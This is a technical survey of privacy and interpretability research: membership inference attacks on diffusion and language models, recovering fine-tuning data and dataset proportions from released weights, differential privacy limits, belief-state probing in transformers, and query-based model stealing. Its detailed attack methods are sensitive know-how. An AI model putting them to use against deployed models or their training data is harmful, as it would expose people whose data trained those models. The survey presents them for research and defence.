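An attack gives each candidate a score and flags it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's success. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training set (members). An attack with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 90 members and 990 non-members, so only 8% of the photographs it flags are members. An attack with rates of 30% and 0.1% flags 30 members and about 10 non-members, so about three quarters are members. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would be 90% accurate and the second only 65%. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate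 of 1% or 0.1%, where random guessing would have a true-positive rate of the same 1% or 0.1%.

Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### What each kind of access offers

An investigator who has only generated samples can measure how close a candidate image is to the nearest sample. This works if the model reproduces its training images, but a candidate may also resemble the samples just because it is a typical picture. Researchers first developed such attacks for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Matsumoto and colleagues adapted one to diffusion models in 2023, but Pang and colleagues report that it had limited success.

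Access to the denoiser is much more useful because the investigator can compute the training loss on the candidate. This loss tends to be lower for images in the training set, because training reduced it on those images. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability it gives the candidate text, so access to probabilities is enough. Rao and colleagues classify attacks that use the denoiser's loss as grey-box, while Pang and colleagues classify them as white-box.

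Anyone with the weights can also compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Two candidates with the same loss can have different gradients. For example, a toy model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be 0.1 too high at both x = (1, 0) and x = (0, 3). The squared error is 0.01 at both points, but the gradient, which is twice the prediction error times x, is (0.2, 0) at the first and (0, 0.6) at the second.

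### Losses and gradients on the same diffusion models

Pang and colleagues compared attacks based on losses and gradients. They trained diffusion models with about 114 million weights on 8,000 images from each of two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also trained an open version of Google's text-to-image model Imagen, with about 250 million weights, on 30,000 captioned photographs from the MS COCO collection.

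A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, which is too many to work with, so Pang and colleagues reduced each layer's gradient to its squared length and used only ten evenly spaced noise levels out of 1,000. They then trained shadow models, which share the target's design but are trained on data the attacker chose, and fitted a classifier to tell the shadow models' training examples from other examples. One version of the attack averages the losses over the ten noise levels before computing a gradient, and the other computes a gradient at each level and averages the squared lengths. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the losses alone.

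| Training images | Losses | Gradient of the average loss | Average over gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 82.9% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 93.7% | 74.3% |
| MS COCO (Imagen) | 1.1% | 62.7% | 97.6% |

These are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They seem to show that the weights reveal far more than the losses, but the attack on the losses may just have been weak.

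A clear sky is easier to denoise than a crowded street, whether or not either image was in the training set, so an attack should compare each image's loss with what is normal for that image. Tang and colleagues do this by training small networks on images that the model was not trained on. Each network uses only the image to predict a threshold that the loss would fall below just 0.1% of the time if the image were not in the model's training set. The attack then classifies each candidate by a vote of seven such networks, each with 5,666 weights.

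On a diffusion model trained on half of CIFAR-10, this attack found 99.86% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With one threshold for all images, the same loss measure found 0.7%. The 99.86% figure is surprisingly high, because such tiny networks would have to predict an unfamiliar image's normal loss very precisely. The attack needs only the denoiser's outputs, so if the result holds up, almost all the membership information in that model was available without gradients.

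It also does not show which kind of attack is better. Tang and colleagues list gradient results next to their own, but those gradient results are identical to the ones Pang and colleagues got by attacking a different model trained on fewer images.

### Membership from a single score

Rao and colleagues' attack, from September 2025, needs only one query and no shadow models. It gives the denoiser the clean candidate as though it contained a little noise, and measures the length of the noise vector that the network predicts. A network that had fitted its training set perfectly would predict almost no noise for a training image, because m(x), its estimate of the clean image, would be almost identical to the image. For an image vector of length 30 and noise of size 0.1, the predicted noise would have length 1.5 if the candidate were a training image, and about 20 if it were not and m(x) lay a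 distance of 2 from it.

Real networks separate the two groups less cleanly. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 images, the attack found 36% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 24% for the ordinary loss with a single draw of noise. Averaging over 30 noised copies of the candidate raised the figure to 45%. Tang and colleagues report 99.94% at the same false-positive rate, also using a CIFAR-10 model that Duan and colleagues had released. How an attack uses the denoiser therefore seems to matter a lot.

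The attacks found a much smaller share of members when models were trained on large collections. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, continuing its training on a smaller dataset. When that dataset was 416 Pokémon pictures, the 30-copy attack found 70% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It found 52% with 2,500 photographs from MS COCO and 6% with 10,000 from Flickr30k. The single-query attack found about 3% of members from Stable Diffusion 1.5's original training data, and the best rival method found 4%. Rao and colleagues did not test gradients, and Pang and colleagues' largest training set had 30,000 images, so these studies do not show whether the weights would reveal more about a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5.

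### Can the weights add anything to the loss?

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that they cannot. Training involves randomness, so the same data can lead to different weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that training on examples z₁, …, zₙ produces weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−(ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ))/T),

where ℓ(w, z) is the loss on z and the temperature T controls how random training is. Under this assumption, adding an example z to the training set multiplies the probability of w by exp(−ℓ(w, z)/T), apart from a constant that is the same for all w. The evidence for membership therefore depends on w only through the loss at z. If we fix the other training examples, the log-odds that z was a member are

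(ℓ₀(z) − ℓ(w, z))/T + the log-odds before looking at the model,

where ℓ₀(z) is a typical loss on z for models that did not train on it. Suppose z is as likely as not to be a member, T is 0.1, its typical loss is 0.5 and its actual loss is 0.2. The log-odds are then 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. If the typical loss were also 0.2, the probability would stay at 50%. Tang and colleagues' thresholds do much the same job as ℓ₀(z).

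Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumed formula for the probability of the weights. The formula holds for a training method that adds specially designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Most developers instead use stochastic gradient descent, whose steps stay fairly large and are noisy because each is computed from a small random batch of examples.

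The difference matters because of how the weights scatter around a minimum of the loss. Suppose the loss near the minimum is 50a² + ½b², where a and b measure how far two weights are from their best values. Moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, and so does moving b by 1, so the two displacements are equally likely under Sablayrolles and colleagues' formula. Under the results that Suri and colleagues use, stochastic gradient descent scatters the weights by roughly the same amount in every direction. The displacement of b is then much less likely because it is ten times as long, but an investigator who knows only the loss cannot distinguish it from the displacement of a.

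Adding an example to the training set slightly shifts the minimum of the training loss, so the final weights contain evidence of whether the example was included. Suri and colleagues derive an optimal score for membership that combines the example's loss, the size of this shift, and how closely the shift aligns with the direction in which the other training examples move the weights. Computing the score requires gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which has about 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 114 million weights. The derivation also assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around the minimum, that training has settled into a steady fluctuation, and that removing one example hardly changes the minimum's shape or depth.

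Suri and colleagues tested a version of this score on small classifiers, comparing it mainly with LiRA, an attack that uses only model outputs. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the candidate and some without, and checks which group's losses on the candidate are more like the target model's. On a dataset of shopping records, the white-box attack found 7.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 1.0%. On two image datasets, the attacks performed about equally well.

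However, the white-box attack also requires knowing every other training record, and it performs much worse without that knowledge. To test whether this explained the advantage, Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge, on a smaller set of shopping records. That attack reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for the white-box attack. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.77 without the extra knowledge, so the loss-based attack evidently used that knowledge poorly, and a better one might narrow the gap.

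If the theory's assumptions about stochastic gradient descent are roughly right, the loss does not contain all the information useful for finding training examples. But Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much better the best white-box attack is than the best attack without the weights.

### Weak signals in language models

Language models train on far more examples than these image models, usually with only one pass over the data. To test how well LiRA works on language models, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights.

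When each model made one pass over the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553. Some earlier papers reported values around 0.8 for language models, but many of them used texts written after the model's training cutoff as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer texts.

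Repeating training data made the attack more effective. With a 44-million-weight model, Hayes and colleagues got an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it, although the total amount of training was the same. With a 140-million-weight model, the AUC was 0.80 after ten passes.

A text can be identified as training data even when it is very hard to get the model to write it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 713 were in the training set. Hayes and colleagues calculated how many attempts it would take to extract these, using the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens right.

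The attack takes a lot of compute because it uses 128 reference models, but all it needs from the target is the probability it assigns to each text. We therefore can't infer from it what an equally thorough attack on the weights would find.

### Recovering fine-tuning data from released weights

Developers often release both a base model and a fine-tuned version, but not the fine-tuning data. The difference between the two sets of weights is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. An investigator can look for texts that would have moved it the same way if it had been trained on them.

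In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics. Then they set the training data aside and tried to find a substitute among Wikipedia passages. They used the fine-tuned model to label the passages and computed how training on each one would change the final layer of the base model and of several blends of the two models. They then chose 1,000 passages whose combined effect would move the weights towards those of the fine-tuned model.

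A new model trained on these passages classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 88% for one trained on the real data and 66% for one trained on random passages. The fine-tuned model labeled the random passages too, so the improvement from 66% to 80% came from using the weights to choose passages.

But the chosen passages were substitutes, and they resembled the original texts only slightly more than random passages did. They contained 85% of the original vocabulary, compared with 82% for random passages. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, a standard measure of distance from the original texts was 1.329 for the chosen passages and 1.331 for random ones, even though the chosen passages worked well as training data. Morris and colleagues therefore recovered much of what the model learned from the fine-tuning data, but little of the text itself.

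*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, workshop paper, July 2026) uses similar information to estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each category, such as sports news. It blends the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 ratios to imitate the missing stages of training. At each simulated stage, it measures how strongly sample texts from each category would push the model towards its final weights. A small network, trained on models that the investigator has fine-tuned with known proportions, turns these measurements into estimates.

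In tests with four datasets, the estimated proportions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 when assuming equal proportions. A baseline that applied membership inference to individual texts and added up the results was off by 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. Using the weights therefore helped, though for BERT it improved on membership inference by less than two points. The method requires labelled examples from the same source as the training data, and Huang and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning sets of only 5,000 examples.

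Unlike membership, these proportions may also show up in samples. If a model has learned to reproduce the mix of news topics in its training data, sports will make up about the same share of the news articles it generates, and anyone can estimate that share by counting articles in the samples.

### What overfitting contributes

Overfitting means fitting the training examples better than new examples of the same kind, and all these membership attacks exploit that difference. Overfitting also made the image models in the previous section lose dimensions as they memorized their data. Longer training can make the attacks much more effective. Pang and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues' loss attack on a CIFAR-10 model found 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% after 200 passes over the data, and 99% after 4,080 passes.

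Changing the training images at random makes it harder for a model to memorize them. When Pang and colleagues randomly flipped images from left to right during training, the accuracy of their loss attack fell from 83% to 52%, close to guessing, while one of their gradient attacks was still 79% accurate. This is some evidence that gradients retain traces of training images that simple loss attacks miss, though a loss attack with a separate threshold for each image might also have found them. Stronger random changes reduced the accuracy of all the attacks to about 50%, but this does not rule out a better attack.

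### A bound for every kind of access

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on what anyone can infer about a single training example. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for every possible training set, adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any resulting set of weights by at most a factor of e^ε.

The limit applies to all kinds of access, because samples, losses and gradients all come from the weights. Any procedure that uses them to flag an example is itself a procedure applied to the weights, so the probability that it flags the example can also change by at most a factor of e^ε. This means the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members, even if the attacker knows all the other training examples. With ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000 and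 the bound is practically useless.

Sablayrolles and colleagues express the limit as a probability. If a share λ of the candidates are members, seeing the weights can raise the probability that a given candidate is a member to at most λ + ε/4. For λ = 50% and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 50.25%.

In practice, developers use a version of stochastic gradient descent that limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise before updating the weights. This method gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because the bound can fail with a small probability. When Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way, their loss and gradient attacks were all between 50% and 51% accurate. Sablayrolles and colleagues note that the protection usually makes the model less accurate.

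Differential privacy protects individual examples, not facts about the dataset as a whole. Raising the share of sports news in a set of 5,000 articles by ten percentage points means replacing 500 articles. The guarantee weakens with each replacement, so a model trained with strong privacy for each article could still reveal the proportions that Huang and colleagues estimate.

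## Hidden states of the data source, recovered from a transformer

Membership attacks target individual training examples, but a network might also contain a description of the process that produced them. Nobody can write down the process behind web text, so researchers study this question with small processes they design themselves, usually hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a fixed set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a visible token and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

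### Tracking the hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a machine that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. In state A it emits 0 and moves to B. In B it emits 1 and moves to C. In C it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A.

Someone who knows the machine but starts watching at a random moment can work out the probability of each state. These probabilities make up the belief state. To update it after a token, we multiply each state's probability by the probability that it emits the token, move the results to the states that come next, and divide by their sum.

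The initial belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for A, B and C. Suppose the first token is 1. A never emits a 1, B always does, and C does half the time, so multiplying each state's probability by its chance of emitting a 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1/6. B leads to C and C leads to A, so the 1/3 moves to C and the 1/6 moves to A. Dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3).

If the next token is 0, it came from A or C, and both products are 1/3. A leads to B and C leads to A, so the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the third token is also 0, the machine must have been in A and is now in B. The belief is then (0, 1, 0), and the observer always knows the state from then on.

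A belief contains more than the probabilities of the next token. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "01", when the machine is certainly in C. But the next two tokens are "00" half the time after "01" and never after "10".

A recurrent network, which carries only a fixed-size state from one token to the next, has to distinguish these cases to predict later tokens well. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it distinguishes them.

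### Beliefs in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two harder machines. The first, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Each state usually persists and usually emits its own token, but an observer who sees only the tokens can never be certain of the state. The observer's possible beliefs about the state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

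Shai and colleagues ran the trained network on every possible input, recorded a list a of 64 activations from its last layer, and computed the correct belief for each input. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c for which Wa + c best matched the belief. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal. The fit was about as good on inputs left out of the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

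But Mess3 cannot show that the activations contain more than the outputs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that beliefs about Mess3's hidden state are a linear function of the next-token probabilities. Anyone with access to those probabilities can therefore plot the same fractal without the activations. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, a state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own token with probability 0.85, so the probability that the next token is state A's is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A. If the network gives that token a probability of 0.5, the belief in A is 0.586.

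The second machine emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the machine's hidden state, and many of them imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. The true distances between the beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances (R² = 0.95), while the distances between their next-token probabilities explained 31%. The network therefore distinguishes between beliefs that imply the same next-token probabilities.

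Finding these beliefs required the activations of all layers together, because no single layer represented them well. The last layer need not represent distinctions that have no effect on the next token. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts this machine perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so perfect prediction does not require a linear representation.

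### Decoding a belief and changing it

A regression can also find a pattern that the network never uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested for this on the original Mess3 network. They fitted a regression, edited the activations along the directions it found, and checked whether the predictions changed to match the new belief.

Edits along the directions found by ordinary regression barely changed the predictions, although the regression decoded the beliefs with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The activations hardly vary along these directions, so the regression had to give them enormous weights. The directions were almost perpendicular to those that Emneby and colleagues found by searching directly for edits that work. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded the beliefs less accurately, with an error of 0.004. But edits along its directions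 moved the predictions almost exactly as they should, with an error of 0.002 compared with 0.21 for ordinary regression.

Either method can read off the belief, but showing that the network computes its predictions from the belief requires successfully editing it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports such edits in transformers trained on the behaviour of interacting agents. The networks represented a separate belief about each agent. After researchers replaced one of these beliefs, the network predicted the altered situation almost as well as it predicts the real one.

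Even a successful edit does not show that the network updates beliefs token by token. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state machine and found that it mostly attended to a few recent tokens. A linear formula using only the last eight tokens reproduced its output weights almost exactly. Such a fixed window can approximate the belief without a running update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives a different account, in which attention performs a restricted form of the update at all positions in parallel.

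### Large language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for beliefs in six open language models, the largest with nine billion weights. They gave each language model strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed for the study. The language model therefore had to infer both the hidden Markov model and its current state from the string. Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

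These figures overstate the evidence. For three of the four families of machines, activations from strings of independent random letters also gave a high R². With thousands of activations, a regression can reconstruct much of the beliefs from the recent letters alone. It is more convincing that the real strings usually gave a higher R² than the random ones, and that for two families the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. Editing the beliefs also shifted the models' predictions, though perhaps only through the part of the belief that determines the next token.

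Balcells and colleagues fitted a readout to the models' intermediate activations. In most cases, it predicted the next letter more accurately than the models' own final probabilities, so the models computed something useful that their outputs did not fully reflect. But the readout was trained on the correct probabilities, and a similar correction applied to the final outputs might close part of the gap.

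### Looking for unknown states

All these regressions need the correct beliefs as training data, and only someone who already knows the machine can compute them. The regressions can confirm that a network represents the hidden states, but someone studying an unknown source would need a method that doesn't require the correct beliefs.

Counting the dimensions that a transformer's activations occupy can reveal structure in its data source. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five machines in parallel, encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 tokens, and trained a transformer on the tokens. Nothing in the tokens marks the division into five machines. Each machine has a three-dimensional state, so a joint belief about all five can vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.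 After training, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations. Principal component analysis can establish this without any knowledge of the machines.

Nobody knows the correct hidden states for ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on such text, for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four hidden states would form. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed a test that required position within the shape to predict next tokens better than any single feature did. None of the three randomly assembled control groups passed.

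Editing the activations also supported the interpretation for only one of the five. The corners of that one seemed to stand for the third, first and second person. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best control group, so the evidence is weak, and Levinson calls it preliminary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so controls are essential here. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that includes an untrained transformer for comparison and requires any candidate set of states to predict the transitions in new data.

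### What the probe itself learns

A powerful probe can compute an answer itself from traces of the input. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, developed a control for this using programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. They trained a language model with 350 million weights on examples that each contained an initial grid, a final grid, and a program of six to ten actions leading from one to the other, but none of the grids in between. Then they trained probes to predict, from the activations after each action, where the robot was, which way it faced, and whether a rock was in front of it.

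For the control, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same activations but computed the answers under different rules. "Turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward, and "move" turned it right. These rules are as easy to apply to a list of actions as the real ones, so a probe that works out the answers entirely by itself should do equally well with both. If it does better with the real rules, the language model must have contributed something to the answers. Jin and Rinard prove this under stated conditions.

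The strongest probe was about 51% accurate for states after six to ten actions, which the model had seen as final grids in training, and about 58% accurate for states after fewer or more actions. The control probes were about 36% and 51% accurate, respectively, so the strongest probe beat the control by 15 points on the familiar states and 7 points on the unfamiliar ones. The raw accuracies alone would have suggested that the model represented the unfamiliar states better.

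The choice of control also matters. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", the difference was around zero. They explain that this swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the two sets of answers are very similar. A difference near zero with such a control therefore does not show that the model has learned nothing.

### Reading beliefs from continuations

In principle, someone with only query access can also recover these beliefs by sampling continuations. In the machine that repeats 0, 1, random bit, only state A can produce "01" as the next two tokens, and it always does. Only B can produce "11", and only C can produce "00", each half the time. So the belief in A is the probability of "01", the belief in B is twice the probability of "11", and the belief in C is twice the probability of "00". If a model has learned this machine, ten thousand two-token continuations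 of a prompt are enough to estimate each belief to within about 0.02.

The same method works for other hidden Markov models. Let η be the belief, written as a row, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities that the machine emits x and moves from one given state to another. The probability that the tokens x₁, …, xₖ come next is

η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ ⋯ T⁽ˣᵏ⁾ **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones that adds up the result. Each continuation thus gives a linear equation for η. Enough continuations determine η completely, except for differences that affect no continuation at all.

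If we replaced state C with two identical copies, no text could show which copy the machine was in. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many machines can generate the same text, and expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest of them. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) supports this with processes whose smallest description uses the mathematics of quantum states. The networks' activations matched that description better than an approximation with ordinary states. So if a smaller machine generates the same text as the original, we would not expect the activations to identify the original either.

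One might also find the robot's position through queries, by giving the language model the initial grid and several possible final grids and seeing which final grid makes the program most probable. This would take many queries for each position, while a trained probe needs only one run of the model.

### Learning an unknown machine

So far, the investigator has known the machine's rules. Learning those rules from samples alone can be infeasible, even if the machine has few states.

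The standard example is noisy parity. A machine emits 100 random bits and then a final bit that shows whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. The final bit is wrong with probability 10%. In *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) write this as a hidden Markov model with about four states per position, each recording the position, the current bit, and whether the count so far is odd.

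Nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret set from samples with errors, for much the same reason as in the learning-with-errors problem behind Gaussian pancakes, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets to try. Without the errors, each sample would be a linear equation for the set, and a few hundred samples would be enough to solve for it.

The problem is easy if the investigator can choose the prefix. They supply 100 bits of which only the first is 1, then sample the last bit. It is 1 with probability 90% if the first position is in the secret set and 10% if it isn't, so a majority vote over fifteen repetitions almost certainly shows whether the position is in the set. Doing this for all 100 positions takes 1,500 queries and finds the whole set more than 99% of the time.

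Suppose a language model predicts the last bit as well as possible. No known efficient method could recover the secret set from the model's ordinary samples, but someone with query access could recover it immediately, without the weights. If noisy parity is as hard as computer scientists believe, a developer with only samples could not efficiently train such a model, just as they could not train an accurate score model of the pancakes.

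### How queries recover the rules

The method for noisy parity is specific to that machine. The general method of Kakade and colleagues uses a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation given that prefix. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows needed to express all the others as weighted sums. It is at most the number of hidden states, however long the sequences are.

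Three rows are enough for the machine that repeats 0, 1, random bit. For example, they can be the rows for the prefixes "010", "100" and "01", after which the machine is certainly in A, B and C respectively. The row for "10" is the average of the rows for "010" and "100", because the belief after "10" is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

The learner finds such a set of basis prefixes and estimates the next-token probabilities after each. It then adds one token to each basis prefix and expresses the resulting row in terms of the basis. These small tables are enough to compute the probability of any sequence. They describe the machine's behaviour without necessarily using its original states.

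Kakade and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time if the learner can look up the exact probability of any continuation. Their proof needed an extra condition when the learner could only sample continuations, and some machines don't meet it, though noisy parity does. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed this condition. The main difficulty is that small errors in the tables can multiply with every token. The paper's algorithm limits this by solving an optimisation problem after each token, which pulls the estimate back towards a valid distribution.

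Every hidden Markov model with a moderate number of states can be learned from queries, though many don't appear to be learnable from samples. These models are too simple to contain a pseudorandom function, which can't feasibly be learned even by someone who chooses its inputs.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long. Kakade and colleagues' bound for a single entry in one of their tables is about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples, ignoring constants, for a basis of three prefixes, two possible tokens, sequences of ten tokens and an error of 0.1. This bound covers the worst case, and simple machines need far fewer samples.

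### From small machines to language models

Similar tables of real language models' outputs are also close to low rank, even though these models are not limited to a few dozen hidden states. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, filled such tables with logits, which are log-probabilities shifted to average zero over the vocabulary. The row for a given prompt was approximately a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated prompts, even nonsensical ones. They then generated a coherent continuation of the original prompt by querying the model only on the nonsensical prompts.

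The weights in that sum act as a hidden state for the prompt, and Golowich and colleagues obtain them from output probabilities alone. These weights need not resemble the network's activations, because two networks with the same output probabilities produce the same table even if their activations differ.

Samples would not be enough to learn this structure in general, because even a rank-2 table of logits can encode noisy parity. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that, with access to the model's probabilities, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn models whose logit tables are close enough to low rank. But their guarantee requires the approximation error to shrink like a high power of 1/d as the rank d grows. In OLMo2-1b, an open language model, they measured a decline of only about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes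 about a thousand times the rank.

They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on a small language model trained on children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy generated text about a baby bear who was very upset, "but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

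## Facts a language model ranks correctly but does not say

A large language model sometimes gives a wrong answer because it never learned the fact. In other cases, its activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, but it hardly ever produces the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this hidden knowledge and defines a way to measure it.

In 2022, before the definition existed, Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes with such labels and found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, their probe distinguished one Mistral model's right answers from its wrong ones with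 an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. When they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some types of question where the model had shown no preference for the right answer.

A high AUC across many questions can be misleading, because a probe might only detect that a question is obscure and give all its answers low scores, without distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare answers to the same question.

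### Knowledge as a ranking

For each question, we collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, and a scorer gives each a number. The model's knowledge K, relative to that scorer, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The full definition also averages over wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording.

An external scorer may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal scorer may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external scorer, by a statistically significant margin.

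Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scorers. The first is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "A" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked to reply A for correct or B for incorrect.

They give the example "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, produced these scores:

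| Candidate | Right? | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs, and a pair is correct if the right answer scores higher. Probability gets three pairs correct, because "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" comes last. P(True) gets five correct. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which does not count, and "Volvo" scores higher than two. The probe gets all eight correct.

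K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so it would reject all six answers if we used it to judge each one with a cut-off of one half.

### Testing three models on obscure facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added its greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. Another language model judged which answers were right. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among those collected, so they added it.

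The internal scorer was a linear probe that read the model's activations after the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. If they had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers.

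The probe had a higher average K than the best external scorer for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, which is equivalent to the difference between a K of 0.5 and a K of 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external scorer, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. This is unlikely to be luck, because the marriage questions had on average more than 200 distinct wrong candidates each, according to counts from Gekhman and colleagues.

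The practical gain was smaller. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12% over greedy answers. When the candidates always included the reference answer, the probe chose correctly 32% of the time. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but using the probe to choose among its own samples improved its accuracy by only one percentage point. Gekhman and colleagues did not report the accuracy of choosing by P(True), so we can't tell how much of the 12% gain requires access to activations.

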